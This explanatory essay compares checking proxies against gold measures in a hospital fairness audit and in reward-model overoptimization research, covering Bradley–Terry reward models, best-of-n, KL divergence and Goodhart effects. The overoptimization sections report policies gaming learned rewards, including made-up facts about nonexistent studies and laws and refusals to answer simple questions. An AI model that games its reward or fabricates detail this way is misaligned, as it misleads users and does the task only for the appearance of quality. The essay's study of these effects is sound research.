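# Checking proxies against a gold measure in fairness audits and in reward-model overoptimization studies

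## What do "proxy" and "gold" mean in the two practices?

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for one that people care about more but find harder to measure. Machine learning depends heavily on proxies because a model can learn only from what somebody has recorded. A gold measure is a more trusted measurement of the same thing, and comparing the two is an old way to test the proxy.

Two groups of researchers compare proxies with gold measures in AI. In fairness audits, the proxy is a score that a hospital, an employer or a court uses to sort people, and the gold measure is independent evidence about those people. Overoptimization is the harm that follows when training pushes an AI system too far toward a learned score. Studies of it treat the learned score as the proxy and a trusted score as the gold measure, and plot both to find where they diverge. The two groups share much of their vocabulary,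 but their procedures differ a good deal.

### Constructs, labels and proxies

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a company that wants software to help it decide whom to promote. The company cares about employee quality, but its personnel database records salaries, not quality, so it lets past salary stand for quality. It then makes a separate, more technical decision to define past salary as a person's average pay over the last three years. More data might improve that definition, but it wouldn't fix the choice of salary to stand for quality, because an employee whose previous managers underpaid her will look like a worse employee however many years go into the average.

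Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they care about but cannot observe directly, such as employee quality. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computing, with socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. Researchers can only infer constructs from observable facts, and every such inference rests on assumptions.

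A model's label is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. Here the label is salary, which serves as a proxy for the construct. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists other examples: medical costs as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's reviews for job performance. These are all plausible choices. People who reoffend are arrested more often than people who don't, but arrests also depend on where the police patrol. When a label tracks its construct more closely in one group than in another, the resulting error is called label choice bias.

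### Scores that select people

In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes programs at American hospitals that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so a health system wants to enroll the patients who would benefit most. Estimating each patient's benefit is a hard causal problem, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and predict need instead.

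To build a risk-prediction model, developers then take one year of insurance claims for many patients, choose a label from the following year (in this case, health care costs), and fit the model to predict the label from the claims. For a new patient, the model computes a risk score from last year's claims. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care physician, who considered whether the program would help.

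Here need stands in for benefit, and cost then stands in for need. The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with records of patients' illnesses, so it bears on the second substitution.

To make such a comparison an auditor needs a definition of bias, and the literature offers several that no score can satisfy all at once. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration by group: people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score, Y for the outcome, and W and B for White and Black patients, the condition is

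E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E stands for the average. The formula leaves open what Y is, and a great deal hangs on that. Imagine two groups of patients who all have the same risk score. Both groups go on to cost $10,000 a head, but patients in the first have three chronic illnesses on average and patients in the second have four. The score is perfectly calibrated for cost and miscalibrated for illness. An auditor who looked only at the label would find nothing wrong.

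### Reward models and the policies trained on them

Companies that train language models also have to deal with a construct, which is what people want from a response. Nobody has a formula for it, but people can look at two responses and say which is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still presents pairwise comparison, followed by optimization against a learned reward, as the basic setup, though developers also use ratings, critiques and demonstrations.

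The first step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The standard recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assumes that each response i has a hidden score r(i), and that a judge's choices reflect these scores with some noise:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

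If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which in practice means raising the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 3.7 has no meaning on its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts each reward model's scores so that the AI system's average score before optimization is zero.

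The second step is to optimize the AI system against the reward model. Researchers call the system a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. There are two common ways to improve the policy.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters a little to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over many rounds. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to preserve the system's existing abilities. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

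Best-of-n draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's parameters. The method is crude, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it often matches or beats more elaborate ones.

With either method, the reward score rises because the procedure selects for it, so a rising score is weak evidence that the responses have improved. Checking for improvement requires another measure. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, that measure is a "gold" reward model, a fixed model that stands in for the human judges.

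### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Such experiments also need a scale for the amount of optimization. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For each of many responses sampled from the optimized policy, researchers divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the original, then take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. At 1 nat, the optimized policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times more likely under that policy than under the original.

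For best-of-n there is a shortcut that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If we rank every possible response by its reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

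Increasing the number of responses drawn from 1,000 to 60,000 raises the distance only from about 5.9 nats to about 10, so best-of-n experiments require a lot of computation well before they reach large distances.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. That should usually hold for paragraphs of free text, but it clearly does not for yes-or-no questions.

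### Where "gold" comes from

The word "gold" was used in medicine before machine learning, and in finance before that. Jones and Podolsky (2015), in *The History and Fate of the "Gold Standard"*, searched the back issues of two leading medical journals for the phrase "gold standard". For about a century it nearly always referred to currency. The earliest use they report that means a model of reliability is in a 1975 review in *The Lancet*, which applied the phrase to new diagnostic criteria for liver disease. By the early 1980s clinical researchers were using it for particular procedures, such as cardiac catheterization. Jones and Podolsky point out that the timing is odd, because the United States had abandoned the financial gold standard in 1971.

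In diagnostic testing, "gold standard" has a fairly definite meaning. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, explains that it is the established test in the field, with which researchers should compare a new one. The established test has this status because of its standing among doctors, which doesn't guarantee that it is right. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* states that no test is perfect and that ignoring the imperfection can make a new test look better or worse than it is.

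For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference test misses 20 of them but gives no false positives. A perfect new test would find all 100, but a comparison with the reference would count 20 of those correct diagnoses as false positives. A worse test that misses the same 20 patients and agrees with the reference on everyone else would appear to catch every case, when it catches only 80%.

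It therefore matters whether the two tests go wrong on the same patients, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out for imaging. Statisticians have formulas to correct for a faulty reference, but the simpler ones require knowing its error rates from another source and assume that the two tests err independently. When the errors coincide, these simpler corrections don't apply, and the problem can't be detected from the comparison alone.

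"Gold" also refers to a measure's role here. A gold measure is whatever the researcher has decided to trust more than the proxy.

### Goodhart, Kerr and a shared ancestry

Both practices grew out of concerns about management and economic policy published in 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law the wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues begin their paper with this adage and define overoptimization as optimizing so hard against a learned proxy that it eventually harms the true objective.

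Steven Kerr's essay on reward systems also dates from 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), collects cases of organizations that reward one kind of behavior but expect another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr attributes this partly to a fascination with "objective" criteria, the simple, countable standards that managers like to set.

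He describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It tracked accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Overpaid customers rarely complained, so the count mostly caught underpayments. The clerks often could not tell which of two procedures a surgeon had performed, and writing to ask would have hurt another target, the share of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

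Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) apply Kerr's idea to algorithms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, whose title echoes his. They argue that a model trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Presumably one reason is that the model may predict its label very well, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the bias.

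The change from rewarding to predicting matters because two things went wrong at the insurance company. Complaints were a lopsided record of accuracy even before the clerks adjusted to them, and the clerks then shifted their behavior toward the side that the record missed. A fairness audit is designed to find the first fault, a label that already misrepresents some people, while an overoptimization study is designed to find the second, a proxy that was serviceable until something began optimizing for it. It is far from clear how much either check can show about the fault it was not designed to find, or how many of its findings would hold if the gold measure shares the proxy's mistakes.

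## How does a fairness audit check a label against an independent measure?

Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, so outside researchers can show that a disparity exists but have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, and they knew which label the manufacturer had trained it to predict. They could test the scores against patients' health, find the cause of the disparity, and train new models on other labels to see whether the disparity shrank.

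### The patients and their scores

The study covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all under risk-based contracts, which pass some of the financial risk of a patient's care to doctors and hospitals. It mainly compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm produced new scores every year, so the researchers counted patient-years, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The average age was about 51. Everyone had insurance (71% commercial, the rest Medicare), so a lack of coverage cannot explain the results.

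The researchers used the race that patients had reported in the hospital's records. They classified patients as Black if they identified as Black, whatever else they named, and as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that this grouping cannot show anything specific to people with several identities, such as Black Hispanic patients.

The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs. Its designers had deliberately left race out.

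The audit compared each score with the patient's health in the year after the claims used to calculate it. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the care program. If the program worked quickly, high-scoring patients would end the year healthier than they would have without it, which would look like an error in the score. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

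### The same test with two outcomes

The researchers ran the calibration test, E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], once with cost as Y and again with illness.

The algorithm passes the check when the measure is cost, which the manufacturer had set out to predict. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, a gap of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059, a gap of 4%. The gaps are similar across the whole range of scores.

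To measure illness, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, using the diagnoses in electronic health records. The algorithm failed this check because Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%.

Some simpler checks would have missed this or even suggested the opposite. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions than White patients (1.9 on average, against 1.2), so the audit had to check whether their scores were high enough given how sick they were. An auditor who looked only for equal representation might have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, because they made up about 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of the patients above the automatic threshold. Their average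 score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th for White patients.

A count of conditions is a crude measure of health. It gives mild and severe diabetes the same weight, and it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. The researchers therefore also compared biomarkers, which are laboratory results and vital signs that indicate how severe a disease is. They used five:

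| Biomarker | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Hypertension |
| HbA1c | Average blood sugar, and so the severity of diabetes |
| LDL cholesterol | "Bad" cholesterol |
| Creatinine | Kidney failure |
| Hematocrit | Anemia |

On all five biomarkers, Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. Systolic pressure differed by 5.7 mmHg and HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points. Using earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Those percentages are rough because they rely on results from other groups of patients and the audit did not count deaths. The biomarker gaps themselves are direct measurements, and they matter because a blood test isn't subject to the same errors as a diagnosis code. If the difference in chronic conditions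 had come only from how doctors record diagnoses, there would be no reason for blood pressure and blood sugar to differ too.

### Why a good cost prediction was a bad health prediction

The two results fit together because the hospital's Black patients cost less than White patients who were equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Matching patients on their specific conditions as well as the number reduces the gap to $1,144, so differences in the mix of illnesses account for less than half of it.

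A little algebra shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that each chronic condition adds b dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and that Black patients cost d dollars less than White patients with the same number of conditions:

White patients: cost = a + b × conditions

Black patients: cost = a + b × conditions − d

If a Black patient and a White patient have the same expected cost, the two right-hand sides are equal, so the Black patient must have d/b more conditions. With d at $1,801 and b at, say, $3,000, that is 0.6 of a condition. The same reasoning applies even though the real relationship between illness and cost isn't a straight line. A more accurate model of cost would only reproduce the gap more closely.

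Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. Their costs were lower only when compared with those of equally sick White patients.

The two groups also used different kinds of care. At the same level of health, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern suggests that Black patients received care late, although the audit can't establish why. The researchers cite other studies for possible causes. Poorer patients may struggle to find transport, time off work or child care even when they have insurance. Trust and the behavior of doctors probably matter too. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care when the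 doctor was Black.

None of these causes is unique to race. In his written testimony to the United States Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argues that cost labels also disadvantage poorer, rural and less educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. This inference is reasonable given the mechanism, but the 2019 audit compared only Black and White patients. An auditor can check only the groups that somebody has recorded and thought to compare. At the same hearing, the physician Mark Sendak said that there were almost no empirical studies of disability bias in the algorithms then in use (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026).

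### How many patients did the algorithm pass over?

A hospital can't work out how many places in its program went to the wrong people from a gap of one chronic condition. Obermeyer and colleagues tried two ways of answering that question and got very different numbers.

The researchers ran a simulation in which they looked for White patients above the automatic threshold who were healthier than Black patients below it. They gave each such White patient's place to a sicker Black patient until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share also rose at every other threshold above the median.

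The other was a relabeling experiment. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race as an input, and changed only the label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalizations), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

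| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing the cost label with chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share, to 26.7%, compared with 46.5% in the simulation. Much of this gap exists because the simulation moved patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have in the year after the score. Hospitals don't have those diagnoses when they enroll patients, so none could have achieved the simulated result. A real model has to predict the illnesses from the previous year's claims, and it makes mistakes.

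The simulation's design also raises its figure for the Black share of the program, because it only swaps White patients out and Black patients in. Imagine a program with three places, held by White patients with one, two and seven conditions. Two Black patients, with six and four conditions, and a White patient with five are below the threshold. The swaps replace the two healthiest patients in the program with the two Black patients, so the program becomes two-thirds Black. If the hospital had admitted the three sickest people, it would have taken those with seven, six and five conditions, and the program would be one-third Black. The simulation shows what it would take to equalize health at the margin by exchanging White patients for Black ones. The paper gives no figure for a program that admits patients on illness alone.

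The starting points also differ, because the 17.7% comes from the commercial algorithm, which the manufacturer had trained on national data, while the 14.1% comes from the researchers' own cost model. The effect of relabeling is therefore the change from 14.1% to 26.7%. This is the more useful estimate for a hospital choosing a model. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of how far the original algorithm was from giving equally sick patients the same score.

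The table also helps explain why nobody had noticed the problem. The three models perform similarly by the usual measures. The best and worst differ by about 4 percentage points in the share of total costs they capture, and by about the same in the share of chronic conditions. But the share of selected patients who are Black differs by 12.6 points. A purchaser comparing the models on accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered much.

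On the other hand, a difference in the Black share doesn't reveal which label is right. The researchers define a test for label choice bias that compares the share of Black patients above the same threshold in two models:

p(B | R > t) = p(B | R′ > t)

Here R and R′ are scores from models trained on different labels, and t is the threshold. If the two sides differ, the labels put different people in the high-risk group. Choosing between the labels requires further evidence, such as the chronic conditions and biomarkers, and a judgment about the program's purpose. If its main purpose is to prevent hospital stays, there is a good case for the avoidable-cost label because it captures the largest share of avoidable costs. That label would select a group that is 21.0% Black.

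Later researchers have looked for ways to spot a poor label in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a metric called AEq, which concerns how readily a model can learn from each subgroup's data. Among patients whom a total-cost model rated high-risk, AEq differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. With chronic conditions as the label, that difference was indistinguishable from zero, but differences between the races remained among lower-risk patients.

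*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same medical case and examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. An input can improve the prediction of cost while making the prediction of need worse. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the nearest specialist might help to forecast spending because people who live far away see specialists less often.

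### What the doctors changed

Doctors decided whether to enroll most of the patients above the 55th percentile, so they could in principle have corrected the scores.

Doctors seem to have corrected very little of the bias. About 1.3% of the sample ended up in the program, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To measure the doctors' effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated random enrollment among patients with similar scores, keeping the real enrollment rate at each score. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. The researchers conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but chance could easily produce the 0.9-point difference (P = 0.83), so the data are also consistent with no correction.

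Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, and ignoring the original score and enrolling whoever had the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. This last group also had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.3% for the patients doctors enrolled. The simulations omit, among other things, eligibility rules and anything a doctor knew that wasn't in the data. Even so, they give little support to the idea that human review will fix a biased score. The doctors received a list already ordered by the algorithm, and nothing on it indicated that "risk" meant cost.

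### The manufacturer's test and the missing sequel

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, only after they had finished their analysis. Optum repeated the work on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. This is a total for the whole dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital. The replication matters mainly because Optum had good reason to look for an error. It also used a far larger population.

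The researchers and the company then tried to fix the problem by replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Some improvement was likely from the start, because the new label included health and the test also measured health. But the size of the improvement shows that ordinary insurance claims already held most of the information the model needed, and that the company had chosen the wrong quantity for it to predict. It doesn't show that patients would have benefited more from the program, or that the index would stay accurate once hospitals had a reason to raise it.

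It is much harder to find out what happened next. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Optum said in 2019 that it appreciated the research but considered its conclusion "misleading". GovTech reported that New York regulators told UnitedHealth that October to stop using the algorithm, which Optum sells as Impact Pro, unless it could show that the algorithm was not discriminatory.

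In February 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff and that together they had rebuilt the algorithm. He said it was "not totally clear what has happened" since then, and he did not know whether the company was selling the old version or the new one. In his written testimony he was firmer, stating that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. Under questioning he supported this by saying that none of the companies that sold cost-predicting algorithms had publicly disavowed them, and that he had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they are not direct evidence that a particular hospital still uses a particular label.

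Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, an undated product page, describes the software as a way to identify the people who will benefit most from health programs and to forecast spending, but it doesn't specify which label the risk score predicts. As of 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the relabeled model was ever deployed in a hospital. The 84% figure comes from a development exercise, and citing it as the amount of bias Optum removed from American health care goes beyond the evidence.

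### From one audit to a general procedure

Obermeyer and colleagues later turned the method into a guide for organizations, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer (2021) explain the reasoning behind it in *To Stop Algorithmic Bias, We First Have to Define It*, an article for the Brookings Institution.

Many organizations don't know how many algorithms they use, so the guide recommends starting with an inventory that lists each one's source, owner, purpose and population. One senior person, called a steward, is responsible for the inventory and for any bias found, with advice from a diverse group of people inside and outside the organization.

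For each algorithm, the organization then writes down the ideal target, which is the information the decision requires, and the actual target, which is the variable the model predicts. In the care-management case, the ideal target was future health needs and the actual target was future cost. This simple step can expose a problem before anyone runs a test, because the organization can no longer use a vague word like "risk" for both.

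The auditor next compares groups by plotting the actual target against the score for each one. This can reveal problems such as unrepresentative training data or a model that doesn't work well in a new population. If the model passes, the auditor repeats the test with the ideal target, which reveals label choice bias. If the algorithm fails, the organization retrains it on a label closer to the ideal target or, if it can't, withdraws it.

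The comparison requires only the model's scores, the patients' groups and some measurement of the ideal target. An auditor doesn't need the model's code, so a company can submit to the test without revealing trade secrets, which is useful to regulators. Finding the cause of a failure and fixing it require more information. In the 2019 audit, the researchers could do both because they knew which label the model was trained to predict and had the data to train replacements.

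Measuring the ideal target is also the hardest part. In his Senate testimony, Obermeyer asked for tests on independent data that the developer had never used, and conceded that such data is hard to get. He pointed to a free testing service from Dandelion Health, a company he co-founded. He also asked for a rule that would cost almost nothing. It would bar developers from claiming that an algorithm predicts "health needs" when it predicts health care costs.

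Bembeneck and colleagues report that they found bias in a wide range of other algorithms, and that biased proxies caused nearly all of it. If that holds generally, most efforts to make algorithms fairer by adjusting the model are changing the wrong thing. But they don't say in the Brookings article how many algorithms they audited or how large the biases were. Some of the work began when health care organizations asked them for help, and those organizations may have had reason to suspect a problem. The method is also especially good at finding label choice bias, so we should expect its users to find a lot of it. Their report is good evidence that the 2019 case was not unique, but we can't infer much from it about how common such cases are.

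California has since built a care-management algorithm that uses thirteen models instead of a single cost score. The state Medicaid agency's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (California DHCS, 2026) describes the models, which predict harmful health events, social risk and underuse of care. The underuse models are designed to identify people who have known health risks but are likely to go without the recommended treatment. A cost model would tend to rate these people as low-risk because their spending is so low. Adults and children rated high in any one of these areas are placed in the high-risk tier, which the agency aims to keep to about 10% of members.

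The agency compared the models' performance across groups by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex. It chose thresholds that met its equity standard for all but one adult group and all but one child group. Those tests used the outcomes that the models had learned to predict, so they correspond to the cost test that the commercial algorithm passed in 2019. As an outside check, four health plans compared the risk ratings of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk members with the plans' own assessments and care records. The agency had built its algorithm partly because it found many existing risk tools too focused on past cost, so when the algorithm and a plan disagreed, either could have been wrong.

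The models also use only claims and eligibility records. They can identify a person with diabetes who has stopped seeing a doctor, but they could miss someone with undiagnosed diabetes. As of April 2026, the state had not decided whether to formally adopt the algorithm.

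## How do overoptimization studies use a gold reward model?

Gao and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of California's outside check by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. They trained other reward models to imitate that model, optimized language models against the imitations, and used the original to check whether the responses had improved.

Overoptimization studies use a gold reward model in place of human judges mainly because human judgements are expensive. Plotting quality against optimization takes many measurements, and neighboring points differ so little that each would need a large number of judgements. A reward model can score millions of responses cheaply. The results then describe quality as the gold model scores it, and don't show whether people would agree.

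### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. It always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the two scores were almost equal, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers set aside 10% of the labeled pairs for testing.

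They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, leaving out two smaller models that did little better than guessing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimization. Neither method used the gold score to pick or reinforce responses, so a rise in it was evidence of better responses, at least by the gold model's standard.

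The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, then leveled off and fell.

This pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 responses by the proxy was the right answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34, which is typical of overoptimization. But the highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the right answer's.

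### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wanted a formula for the average gold score, R, as a function of how far the policy had moved. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both start from zero, the average gold score before optimization. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly it declines later.

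The formulas also give the point at which optimization should stop. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/2β

The gold score peaks at α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

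d = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold score at this peak is β times d. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

This best-of-n example uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The number of draws comes from the best-of-n formula for KL divergence.

| d | KL (nats) | Responses drawn per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
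| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Three-quarters of the possible improvement comes from the first six draws. Going past the peak takes many more draws, and nobody is likely to draw the 24 million responses needed to undo all of the gain. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (also invented), its gain peaks at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and disappears by about 148 nats.

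The most convincing evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new results, since a curve with two free coefficients can fit many different datasets. The researchers chose the formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the curve. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from short distances to longer ones, but the researchers had already seen the longer runs when they chose it. That formula also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried fixing this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but the new version extrapolated noticeably worse.

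The researchers never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though they were optimizing it. The score rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line didn't fit well enough to make predictions.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. The peak is at e^(α/β − 1), so even a modest fall in β moves it much further out.

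More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it. The coefficients changed less regularly with data than with proxy size, and the researchers offered no formula for them.

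Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The study compared only two policies, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

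The two methods of optimization are hard to compare by KL divergence from the original policy, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

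The researchers also tested the KL penalty, which developers often use to prevent overoptimization. At any given distance, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. A well-set penalty will keep the policy near the peak gold score but won't raise that peak. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

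A recent experiment is consistent with this account. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a small KL penalty and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold score. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. Its drops from its peak were small and came from very few runs: 0.067 standard deviations in one run with a looser penalty, and at most 0.007 in runs with tighter ones.

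A plateau can still hide a lot of wasted optimization. Wang and colleagues measured the waste with a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

The index is 0 if the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, and 1 if the gold score didn't rise at all. By the end of training, the average index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and proxy. So roughly half of the improvement in the proxy score did not appear in the gold score.

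Policies trained against different proxies developed different faults. One proxy, built on the Qwen model, gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another, built on Llama, gave high scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained against it often stopped answering. One left 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies were trained on the same comparisons, and the researchers had matched them for accuracy on held-out pairs, so an accuracy test would not have revealed this difference.

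### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The formulas only describe the decline. To explain it, Gao and colleagues used the classification in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

The regressional effect needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error. A response with a very high proxy score probably has a good gold score, but it was probably also lucky with the error. If both quantities follow independent bell curves with an average of zero, then among responses with proxy score x,

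expected gold score = x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the error has a third of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 0.75, and responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1.5. The proxy overstates the improvement, but with noise of this simple kind, more optimization always raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues connect this noise with α because it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

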